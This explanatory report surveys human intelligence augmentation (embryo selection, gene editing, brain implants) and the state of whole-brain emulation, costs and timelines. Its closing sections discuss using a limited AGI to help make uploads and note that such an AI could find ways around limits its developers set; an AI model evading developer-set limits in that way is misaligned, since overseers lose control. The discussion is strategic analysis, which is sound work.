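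1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and keep the ones with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to something large.

Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so nine rounds would raise it by about ten, in four and a half years. If each standard deviation of score predicts 0.45 standard deviations of ability, the final embryo's predicted gain would be 67 IQ points. Benson-Tilsen gets about 50 from a similar calculation with a weaker score. With the stronger score, his full target of 105 points would take about 14 rounds. These calculations assume that every round works as well as the first, but later rounds would add less because selection reduces the genetic variation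 it depends on.

*Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on an effective altruism site, names step 2, making eggs and sperm from stem cells, as the main technical barrier. Most of the progress Branwen describes is in mice and rats, with some in human cells. He guessed that the full method was more than ten years away, perhaps decades, and that the first embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million. Those embryos might be unrelated to the couple who raise the children, because the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding and could not repeat the work for every couple at that price.

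Benson-Tilsen prefers a shortcut called iterated meiotic selection. In meiosis, a cell shuffles its two sets of chromosomes and passes on one set. If technicians could trigger meiosis in cultured cells and keep the resulting cells alive, they could select among those cells without making embryos. He estimates that the same ten standard deviations would then take a few months and very roughly $100,000. Nobody has yet made this work in human cells.

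Turning stem cells into eggs would also help, even without repetition, because a couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos. Branwen expects this to add 15 to 30 points in practice. He is probably too hopeful, since the table above gives 12 points for a hundred embryos with the 2026 score.

### Editing embryos

A gene editor such as CRISPR cuts or rewrites DNA at a chosen place. In principle it can give an embryo helpful variants that neither parent carries, so the gains from editing do not depend on the number of embryos.

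The weakness of embryo editing is that each genetic variant has so little effect. *Embryo editing*, a set of 2016 notes that Branwen later abandoned, puts the largest effect of any variant in one study of intelligence at 0.49 of an IQ point. Even if every edit added that much, a gain of 105 points would take more than 200 edits, and the other variants have smaller effects. In a later comparison of methods, Branwen wrote that editing does not yet scale to more than a few changes, and that any edit may damage DNA elsewhere in the cell.

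Editing also requires knowing which variants cause higher IQ, while selection does not. Most variants in a polygenic score are markers, which correlate with higher IQ because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that affects it. Selecting a whole embryo gets both, but editing only the marker has no effect. For intelligence, geneticists mostly haven't found the causal variants. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, lists a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Visscher and colleagues that modelled the effects of editing many variants at once, but the paper dealt with disease.

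To avoid risking damage to an embryo, a laboratory could edit stem cells, discard the damaged ones and grow a child from a good one. Benson-Tilsen considers that last step the main bottleneck. Sperm and eggs carry a pattern of chemical tags on their DNA that controls which genes an embryo switches on. An ordinary stem cell has a different pattern, and nobody knows how to reset it reliably. Iterated meiotic selection has the same problem, because its final cell must also be able to grow into a healthy baby.

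The law is another barrier. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. British law forbids clinics from implanting edited embryos. Starting in 2015, the United States Congress used clauses in budget bills to stop the drug regulator from considering a trial. Two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, nevertheless announced research on embryo editing in 2025, and both said they aimed to prevent inherited disease.

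### What the large numbers assume

An IQ of 205 is far outside anything geneticists have observed. The calculations behind this figure extrapolate linearly from effects measured among ordinary people, which requires three assumptions to remain true.

One assumption is that the effects keep adding up. Each variant's estimated effect is an average over people with a typical mixture of other variants, and nobody has ever carried nearly all the favourable ones together. Advocates point to farm animals. By one of their estimates, breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, so effects can evidently keep adding up over a very wide range. The critique of embryo selection replies that breeders pick from huge populations over many short generations and control the animals' surroundings, none of which applies to families. That is a good objection to selecting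 among ten embryos but a weaker one to iterated selection, which would imitate the breeders' methods in a dish. A better objection is that gains in weight may be a poor guide to how far intelligence can rise. Breeders can make chickens heavier almost without limit, but the strength of a racehorse's bones soon limits its speed. Some advocates accept that metabolism or the width of the birth canal would eventually limit intelligence, but maintain that the limit is well above the level of any living person.

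The straight line also assumes that the gain has no harmful side effects. Evolution gives a reason to doubt this. If a simple change would have made our ancestors cleverer without harming them, natural selection should already have produced it. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and lists several ways around it. Natural selection is too weak to remove every slightly harmful mutation, so a laboratory could remove more of them. Some drawbacks also no longer matter, such as the extra food needed to fuel a brain that uses more energy.

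Critics also have data suggesting that selecting for intelligence could have side effects. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism, and one of −0.25 between IQ and conscientiousness. It also calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for years of education would raise the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4 times. By contrast, the abstract that Marginal Revolution posted reports no substantial harmful side effects from the 2026 score. Within families, higher scores were associated with better education and lower risk of heart and metabolic disease, and in the American children they were associated with slightly fewer autistic traits. But the search for psychological side effects compared unrelated children and looked at symptoms, not diagnoses. Side effects also grow with the gain in IQ,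 so one that is too small to detect at 7 points would be 15 times as large at 105. Laboratories could counter this by selecting on many traits at once, which Branwen recommends in any case, though they would have to give up some of the increase in IQ where the traits conflict.

Some results suggest that geneticists do not fully understand what their scores measure. One analysis of UK Biobank data compared how genetic variants affect a child's own cognitive ability with how the same variants in the parents are associated with the child's ability. The correlation between the two was −0.59. Taken literally, this would mean that variants that raise a child's ability tend to make parents worse at fostering it. According to the critique, that is probably not true, and the correlation probably reflects some hidden distortion in the data. The developers of the 2026 score tested it by comparing siblings,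 which removes much of the problem from the test but not from the data used to build the score.

Finally, the test has to keep measuring the same thing at extreme scores. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and there is nobody to compare with a score of 205. Within the normal range, the 2026 score seemed to work through general ability, because its links with 20 other traits were roughly proportional to those of measured ability. That does not show whether a genome pushed to the extreme on a 13-question reasoning test would also produce the judgement that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Benson-Tilsen considers IQ a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability.

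The assumptions become more doubtful the further they are extrapolated. A gain of 30 points for a child of average parents would produce someone as intelligent as millions of people already alive, so assuming a linear trend is fairly safe in that case. The same gain for a child of the most gifted parents would produce one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, and the safety argument depends on people like that.

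### Changing adult brains

Methods that work on adults are attractive because the patient could already be an alignment researcher. One is to send gene editors into the brain to install variants associated with higher IQ. Benson-Tilsen sees three difficulties: the editors are hard to deliver to enough cells, they damage some of the DNA they reach, and by adulthood many of the relevant genes are no longer having an effect and the periods when a child's brain learns most easily have passed. He puts an optimistic ceiling on the gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That is a guess, as he admits about most of his numbers, and no trial has tested it. If this ceiling were right, an already exceptional researcher could become more intelligent than anyone alive.

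Brain-computer interfaces are further along as medicine than as a way to raise intelligence. Electrodes in the brain pick up signals from neurons, and software decodes them so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or speak through a computer. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and he used it to play chess by thought. Such devices restore abilities lost to injury or illness, but none has made a healthy person more intelligent.

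Today's brain implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so simply adding more is not an option. Even with a perfect connection, programmers would not know what to send through it, since nobody can write code that does a useful part of a person's thinking. Benson-Tilsen therefore proposes connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, so that the neurons can learn to use the link. Long-distance wiring takes up about half the volume of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that such connections matter for intelligence. Joining distant parts of one brain would need the million connections. He expects that joining two people's brains will be possible sooner, because it might need only a hundredth as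 many, but he is not sure that it would help much with philosophical problems.

A more speculative proposal is to add brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compared this with implants and concluded that implants alone could not keep up with advanced AI, but that combining the two might. This conclusion follows from his assumptions that a person's consent is genuine only if the brain itself makes the decision, that added tissue counts as brain but a machine does not, and that either could expand without limit. The model includes no measurements from people or animals, so it cannot show how much either method would raise intelligence.

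In *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen argues against starting with smaller aids, such as drugs or brain stimulation, because the hard part is finding a good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all. Anyone who has found such a reason can probably develop the method into a strong one.

### The wait for a researcher

A child conceived with embryo selection in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 25, a normal age for starting serious research, in 2052. Von Neumann published mathematics before he was 20, so someone with his gifts might be doing useful research by 2047.

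For the stronger methods, the wait for children to grow up can start only once the technology works. If laboratories learn to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells by 2036, which is optimistic, nine rounds of selection would take until 2041, and the resulting children would turn 25 in about 2067. The meiotic shortcut would save about four years. More money could speed up the laboratory work but not the children's development.

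| Method | Predicted gain | Main obstacle | Working researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 1 to 7 points | Few embryos per couple | Around 2050 |
| Iterated selection | 50 to 67 points on paper, less in practice | Eggs and sperm from human stem cells | 2060s, if the technology works by 2036 |
| Embryo editing | Under half a point per edit | Finding causal variants; making many safe edits; legal bans | 2060s, on the same assumption |
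| Gene editing in adults | At most 30 to 45 points | Delivery to the brain | Soon after a treatment works |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Unknown | At least 100 times more connections | Soon after a device works |

The dates for the embryo methods also leave out the time needed to check that they are safe. Responsible researchers would want to see a first group of children grow up healthy before producing thousands more, which could add another twenty years. This delay might be acceptable under a long halt on AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time, but that depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive.

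## How close is a working upload of a human brain?

Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal, not even of a worm with 300 neurons, and most forecasts put a human upload several decades away. If uploading did become possible, a copy of a working alignment researcher could begin work on the day it first ran, because it would not have to grow up first.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the most thorough recent account of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The report follows up a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom.

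### From a brain to a running program

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain by any means, while an emulation gives them for the same internal reasons. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could simulate the writer's style and opinions. It would probably make up an answer about a childhood event the diary left out, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report no memory of it. Uploads that check AGIs would often face situations unlike anything in their past, so the ordered path needs emulations.

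Making one takes six steps:

1. **Record the living brain.** Microscopes or electrodes track neurons while the animal senses and acts. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a method called optogenetics, and watch how the others respond.
2. **Preserve and scan it.** After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope.
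3. **Build the connectome.** Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from section to section. People then correct its mistakes, which is known as proofreading.
4. **Work out how each cell and synapse behaves.** Modellers give every neuron an equation and every synapse (the junction between two neurons) a strength, and adjust them to fit the recordings.
5. **Run the model in a body.** A simulated or robotic body feeds the model sensations and carries out its movements.
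6. **Test it against the original.** Modellers compare its activity and behaviour with recordings they held back, and check that silencing a neuron has the same effect in the model as in the animal.

Step 2 destroys the brain, so nobody can make more recordings afterwards. Step 1 can barely be done in people. Surgeons have recorded about 100 of the human brain's 86 billion neurons at once with a single probe, typically for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. The optical methods that reach far more neurons in animals require genetic modification, which rules them out for people at present. The makers of a human upload would therefore have to infer from the structure of a dead brain how its cells behaved when it was alive. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem.

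### What researchers have mapped and recorded

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned and traced; proofreading unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, in a female brain and a male nervous system | Individual cells in the top third of the brain; the rest only as a blur |
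| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million, or about 1%, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 |

Even in the cubic millimetres of brain mapped so far, people have not checked most of what software has mapped. In the mouse sample, software detected about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 proofreaders had corrected only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry neurons' signals. In the human sample, taken from a patient during epilepsy surgery, software found about 16,000 cells, and the first release included 104 that people had proofread.

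Biologists published the worm's wiring map in 1986, after 15 years of work, but the map alone has not been enough to emulate the worm. One of the better models, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces a realistic zigzag crawl. Part of the difficulty is that the map leaves out some of the signals between neurons. When one group activated neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses across more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

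Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity for about 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

This is why a three-page summary of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), says the main barrier is "not hardware or algorithms" but the need for more and better experimental data. The largest simulation of a human brain so far supports this view. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press article by Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, says that researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. They had no human connectome, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show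 a single cell. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. So computers are already big enough to run a rough simulation of a human brain, but nobody has the data to build an accurate one.

Hardware still matters because the safety argument depends on speed. The Fudan model ran 120 times slower than a real brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) estimates that a simulation at normal speed would need about 10 billion billion calculations per second and one to three million gigabytes of memory. Salamon's uploads, which think 1,000 times faster than people, would need roughly 1,000 times as much calculation per copy. The first upload might therefore be slower than the person it came from.

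Mapping will probably stay ahead of recording. A preserved brain can be scanned slowly, whereas a living one has to be recorded quickly and through its own tissue. In a mouse, scattered light hides individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. According to the summary, data-gathering ability has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, going from a million neurons to 86 billion would take about 70 years, even if physics allowed it.

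### What a connectome would cost

The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and recent zebrafish projects have cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* extrapolates the trend to about $1 by 2030 and shows budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. At $100 per neuron, a mouse would cost $7 billion and a human $8.6 trillion. To meet those budgets, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $14 for the mouse and $1.16 for the human.

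Price per neuron is a rough guide because scanning has to cover all the tissue, and mammals' neurons are more spread out than a zebrafish larva's. A mouse brain has about eight times as much tissue per neuron as the larva's brain, and a human brain has about twenty times as much.

Estimates of the money and time needed to map a mouse brain have fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the project would take up to 17 years. Schons, who reports those figures in his Asimov Press article, now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough.

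Proofreading made up at least 95% of Wellcome's total, so most of the difference has to come from there. Schons relies on three advances:

- **Expansion microscopy.** A swelling gel enlarges the tissue up to twenty times, so that light microscopes can do work that used to need electron microscopes.
- **Protein barcodes.** The nonprofit E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which show up as distinct colours. Software can then recognise two separated fragments as the same cell.
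- **Better tracing software.** Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour.

Schons's figure is equivalent to $1.43 per neuron, close to the trend's projection for 2030, and depends on all three advances working at full scale. At PATHFINDER's rate, a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours. If those are hours of computer time, 150 copies of the program could finish in five years. If they are hours of human work, then even at $20 an hour they would cost $130 million, more than Schons's total budget, unless the barcodes removed much of the remaining work. E11 Bio's published test made tracing eight times more accurate, but it covered only a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is over 40,000 times larger. Imaging also has to become much cheaper, since Wellcome's figure for imaging alone is two to three times Schons's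 total.

E11 Bio uses viruses to carry the barcode genes into living neurons, which then make the proteins. Someone who wanted to be uploaded this way would therefore need the treatment well before death, and the method could not help with a brain already in storage.

### The digital fly

The fruit fly is the best test of how useful a complete brain map is. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Proofreading took 33 person-years.

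Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned the map into a working model the same year. Each of their neurons adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. When one neuron fires, it changes the input to the next by

*s* × *n* × *W*

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two, which comes from the map. The sign *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and software predicted it from the microscope images. *W* is the strength of a single synapse. Shiu's group used the same *W* throughout the brain, and chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would drive one feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

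The model did well for something so crude. When the group activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Of 164 predictions they could check against experiments, 91% were right. But nearly all of these concerned feeding or antenna cleaning, whose circuits biologists already understood well.

On 7 March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and some journalists wrote about uploading minds. Shiu is now Eon's chief engineer. He also co-wrote the 2025 report, whose web edition discloses his stake in the company.

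*Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, examines the demonstration component by component. Eon combined existing components and added the loop between them, in which the body's sensors excite the brain model, the model's outputs move the joints, and the movement changes what the sensors detect.

| Part of the fly | Where it came from |
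|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measured in one female fly |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Predicted by software from the scans |
| Strength of a synapse | One number for the whole brain, tuned on the feeding circuit |
| Firing thresholds and timing | The same for every neuron, based on earlier studies |
| Vision | A separate model, with measured wiring and other settings trained on a motion-detection task |
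| Body | An existing mechanical model built from scans of a different fly |
| Link from neurons to joints | Designed by engineers and partly trained |
| Learning, hunger, mood-altering chemicals | Missing |

The link to the joints is the weakest part. FlyWire maps the brain but not the muscles, and nobody had scanned that fly's body, so Eon's engineers had to invent a way to turn firing rates into leg movements. A well-trained link can make almost any brain appear to control a body well. Less than three weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed this by connecting the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body through a small network trained on how real flies walk. The result, which they called a digital sphinx, walked convincingly on six legs, although a real fly uses more neurons to drive its legs than the worm has in total.

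Eon's brain model is much better founded than the sphinx's, since it is at least based on the right species. But the sphinx shows that nobody can judge an upload by watching it move. A better test is to silence or activate particular neurons in the model, then check whether doing the same in live flies has the predicted effect. Eon had not published a peer-reviewed account of its fly by early October 2026. Its announcements also mention 95% accuracy, a figure that does not appear in Shiu's paper.

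Connectomes can still be very useful as constraints. Researchers fixed the vision model's wiring to match the measured connections, then trained the missing settings until the model could detect motion. Its activity agreed with about 25 independent studies, even though they had not fitted it to any recordings of neurons. In September 2026, the journal *Cell* published the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. It includes the nerve cord between the brain and the legs, so researchers should have to guess less when they build future models.

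The most serious omission for the ordered path is learning. In a real fly, experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, but in Shiu's model every synapse keeps its initial strength. Davidad, a researcher who has proposed a crash programme to upload people, has warned that a human upload with this defect might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Such an upload could answer questions about its past but could not follow a research project from one day to the next, let alone study an unfamiliar AGI. To fix this, modellers need to know the rules by which synapses change, and they cannot get these from one scan because it captures the brain at a single moment.

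### How much detail does an upload need?

If wiring and synapse counts were enough, a human upload would mostly be a matter of money. Davidad thinks they are not enough. He discussed his plan with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the organiser, who writes as jacobjacob, in a 2023 dialogue, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*

He begins with an argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry. People can react in a fraction of a second, so neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can drift across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much further, so fast signals over longer distances must be electrical. In living tissue, voltage differences exist only across cell membranes. Fast thought must therefore depend on membranes and synapses, and a scan could leave out nearly everything else.

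Davidad accepts most of this, but he objects to treating all membranes alike. Proteins in the membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones and control how quickly a neuron fires and recovers. He guesses that at least dozens of kinds matter, and that anyone building an upload would need to know how densely each kind covers each part of each neuron. He gave about a 70% chance that these proteins will be a blocker.

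The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung is more optimistic because he thinks the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, and that a cell's shape is enough to tell its type and so how it behaves. Davidad doubts this because he thinks memories are stored largely in the relative numbers of receptor proteins at different synapses. Two neurons of the same type could then look alike but hold different memories. He allows that the size of a synapse might reveal its strength, in which case a scan of shapes would be enough.

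The answer makes a large difference to the price. Davidad worked out both versions during the conversation. To see proteins, technicians would expand the brain elevenfold in each direction, which turns 1,400 cubic centimetres into about 1.9 cubic metres, and image it with light microscopes:

1. One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
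2. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so it needs roughly 600,000 microscopes.
3. At $200,000 each, they cost about $120 billion.

If shapes are enough, powerful X-rays from a particle accelerator could scan the same volume much faster. He estimated that 300 X-ray stations, at $10 million each, would finish in ten years and cost $3 billion. This assumes X-ray imaging can be made ten times faster than it was in 2023. Neither total includes the cost of research, tracing the neurons or building the model.

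To find out whether shape predicts protein levels, researchers would have to measure both in samples from every brain area. Even the approach that infers protein levels from shape therefore requires protein labelling, though only for the samples. Labelling has progressed since the dialogue, in which Davidad suggested repeatedly washing out one set of labels and adding another. In 2024, one group used repeated rounds of staining to see more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. That is close to the number he thinks matter, but the volume was tiny.

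Thiergart raised the possibility that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, matter too. Glia affect how fast neurons conduct signals and how synapses change. Davidad gave about a 30% chance that they would be a blocker. He pointed out that any scan would include them, and that whatever they compute probably also depends on membrane proteins. Sandberg suspected that they do a fair amount of slow computation, which would need memory more than processing power, but said that few people study them.

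A reader of the dialogue objected to the argument from reaction times because most of the thinking people care about takes minutes rather than fractions of a second, which gives slower chemical changes time to matter. A model of only the fast electrical activity might be able to catch a ball but not work through a proof. The objection seems right, especially for uploads that are supposed to do research.

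Sandberg worried most about factors that nobody has thought of. When a model doesn't match the brain, the fault could be in the program, the scan or the experiment, or the model could lack something essential. He feared that teams would keep adjusting settings until a bad model fitted the data, and never discover what was missing. Results from fly and worm models suggest that he is right to worry. Shiu's group could get good results by adjusting a single number, and Brunton's could produce walking with a model of the wrong animal's brain. Critics of the Blue Brain Project, a long effort to model rat cortex in great detail, similarly complained that different combinations of settings can produce the same overall activity, so a match does not prove that the mechanism is right.

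Davidad proposed practising uploading on organoids, small lumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid while it was alive, scan it and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recordings. This would test the whole method on human cells, cheaply and many times over. But an organoid has no behaviour or memories to check, and Thiergart added that some processes may exist only in a whole brain. Sandberg proposed a complementary exercise in which programmers disguise an artificial network as brain tissue, generate a fake scan of it and try to recover what it computes. They could check the result because they would already know what the network computes.

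Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle the dispute. They want teams to gather every kind of data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then find out which details a model can leave out. Such a project would cost at most a few hundred million dollars for a brain with under a million neurons, and most decisions about a human upload could wait for its results.

### When might it happen?

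In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute where one of the report's authors works, gave scientists' estimate that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly could arrive in three to eight years, between 2029 and 2034. The scientists expected a human emulation to take a few decades. They work in the field, so they know it best but also have reasons to be hopeful about it.

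Schons likewise expects the first human emulation "in the next few decades". He bases this on recent advances, cost trends, about 3,500 hours of research with his colleagues, and conversations with more than 50 researchers. He found the idea absurd in 2023, which shows how much the forecasts depend on a few technical results. The cost trends he relies on are mostly for mapping, which has advanced faster than the rest of the pipeline.

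Davidad's date is the earliest. He described his plan as one that might produce human uploads before 2040, "maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". Nobody has started the project, and the date is his estimate of how long the work might take if it were funded and the protein problem could be solved. He thought that problem was more likely than not to be a blocker.

Sandberg's median estimate of 2064 comes from a Monte Carlo model he published in 2014, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and calculates an arrival date from each set. This shows how the separate uncertainties combine, but the result is only as good as the ranges Sandberg chose, a decade before anyone had mapped the fly's brain. Scanning has become cheaper since then, which is a reason to expect an earlier date. But there is also reason for caution, because researchers have had the worm's wiring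 for forty years and still don't have a working upload of it.

Most forecasters expect AGI sooner. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, while the median in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047. Uploads could come first only if AGI were late or someone paid for something like davidad's programme. His microscopes alone would cost $120 billion, whereas Eon Systems raised $3.5 million in its first major funding round, in December 2025.

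## Could a limited AGI produce the uploads?

Most forecasters expect AGI to arrive before the first human upload. If it does, the only way to have uploads before superintelligence may be to let a limited AGI help make them, as in route 4. AI already does much of the work of mapping brains. The work it cannot yet do seems to need an AI close to a capable general researcher, and people would have to trust that AI before any uploads existed to check it.

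### How much the AI would have to do

In her 2011 talk, Salamon spoke of getting emulations from a "partially controlled AGI system" but didn't say which steps it would take over. She listed the inputs that emulation needs: hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience (knowing how to interpret the images). She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so an AGI would presumably help most there.

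MIRI's 2017 plan gave its limited AGI a larger role. The AGI would perform what MIRI's circle calls a pivotal act, a single action that permanently changes the odds. One example that circulated was to upload trustworthy people and let them think for 1,000 subjective years. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out such an act if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%.

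Carlsmith's narrow "scientist AI" would have to do less. He distrusts the idea of a pivotal act because he thinks it assumes the world is doomed without one and leaves out how much many developers and governments could reduce the risk by each doing a little. In his view, no single AI has to make the uploads, since different laboratories could use different tools for different steps.

### Which jobs AI can take over

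In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad ranked the jobs by how soon AI could speed them up, starting with the easiest:

1. **Image analysis.** Software turns raw images into a connectome. Deep learning began to speed this up substantially in 2017.
2. **Modelling.** Modellers work out from the connectome how the nervous system behaves. He thought this needed more mathematical structure than deep learning usually has, but was not far off.
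3. **Smarter imaging.** Software steers a microscope's beams and lenses to wherever a measurement would be most informative, so that each scan needs fewer electrons or photons.
4. **Engineering.** Someone has to design better microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice tissue.
5. **Manufacturing.** Someone has to plan production of the microscopes at low cost and deal with failures, repairs and spare parts.

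He thought an AI that could do the fifth job would be close to a superintelligence able to maintain a fleet of robots without human help. But people already run large factories. At one per square metre, davidad's 600,000 microscopes would fill a floor about the size of Tesla's factory in Nevada. If every doubling of output cut the price by 20%, each microscope in the last batch would cost 1.4% as much as the first one built. The project would need about 100,000 technicians, which is a lot to organise but doesn't require AGI.

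Sandberg named a job not on the list, which is working out what a model lacks when it does not match the living tissue. AI assistants could rule out ordinary mistakes in parallel, but finding a missing ingredient takes a deep understanding of the field and good decisions about which experiments to run next. Sandberg said in 2023 that AI agents short of AGI had not yet been useful for this job. Another participant replied that automating the other steps would still help a great deal. A team that now has to work out what is missing a few times a week could do so a few times a day.

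Sandberg's point also explains why davidad and Salamon seem to disagree about modelling, which davidad ranked second easiest and Salamon considered the bottleneck. Adjusting a model whose components are known is an optimisation problem, which AI is good at solving. The difficult part is deciding what the components are, and that is the most likely reason to want an AGI.

### What AI already does for brain mapping

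Google's tracing program, PATHFINDER, first divides the images into pieces of nerve fibre. It then proposes ways to join them and checks whether the resulting shapes are plausible for a neuron. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested it on axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, in a sample of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. They calculate that people could proofread its tracing of a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed.

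A later improvement was much smaller. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a model that learned from 1,795 human-checked axons to generate new ones that experts could not tell from real ones. When synthetic shapes made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, its errors fell by 4.4%. Over a whole mouse brain, that would save 157 person-years of proofreading.

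If 4.4% of the errors would take 157 person-years to fix, all of them would take about 3,600. At PATHFINDER's quoted speed, a mouse brain would take 6.5 million hours. That is nearly the same total if these are hours of human work, so they almost certainly are. Januszewski and Rieger describe a human brain as a thousand times larger than a mouse's, so at the same rate, proofreading one would take 360,000 people ten years.

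Mapping even a fly's nervous system takes a lot of human checking. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which presents the map of the male fly, reports that 29 experts spent three years correcting the software's tracing, about 44 person-years of work in total. E11 Bio (2025), the developer of the protein barcodes, reports over a million manual corrections for about 1,500 neurons in the mouse sample.

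AI can also take over some of the correcting. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on human proofreaders' decisions. On the male fly, the model could have delivered 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure for a fifth of the cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken one person four years. This made the fly's wiring 1.3 percentage points more complete, so most of the fragments were minor.

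### The circularity

These programs are narrow, and developers can check them without uploads. But to do the work Sandberg described, finding out what a brain model lacks, an AI would have to form hypotheses in an unfamiliar field, design experiments and notice its own mistakes. An AI with those abilities could probably also do AI research or find ways around the limits its developers had set. It would need a thorough check before anyone used it, but the ordered path relies on uploads for such checks, and none would exist yet.

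Yudkowsky makes a more general version of this objection, which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes with approval. He says that nobody has successfully named a "pivotal weak act", meaning something that an AGI too weak to be dangerous could do and that would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later.

Critics of uploading as the pivotal act also argue that by the time anyone can run uploads, somebody can run dangerous AI. A computer that can run an upload can run at least one program as intelligent as a person, and probably others that are more efficient. One response is that a limited AI might design very fast computers for the uploads alone. That would still leave the neuroscience to be done, which the person who suggested the idea thought was the harder problem.

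The hardware argument shows only what somebody could build by then, so a halt or a large enough lead would answer it. The argument about abilities is harder to answer, but it is a matter of degree. Today's researchers would have to show that the limited AGI was safe for one job, in a confined setting, with people inspecting its work. The uploads would later have to judge much stronger systems with much more freedom. Today's researchers may be able to do the first check even if nobody can yet do the second. But relying on this gives up part of the case for uploads, because route 4 would then depend on today's researchers telling a safe AGI from a dangerous one at least once.

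### Ways around it

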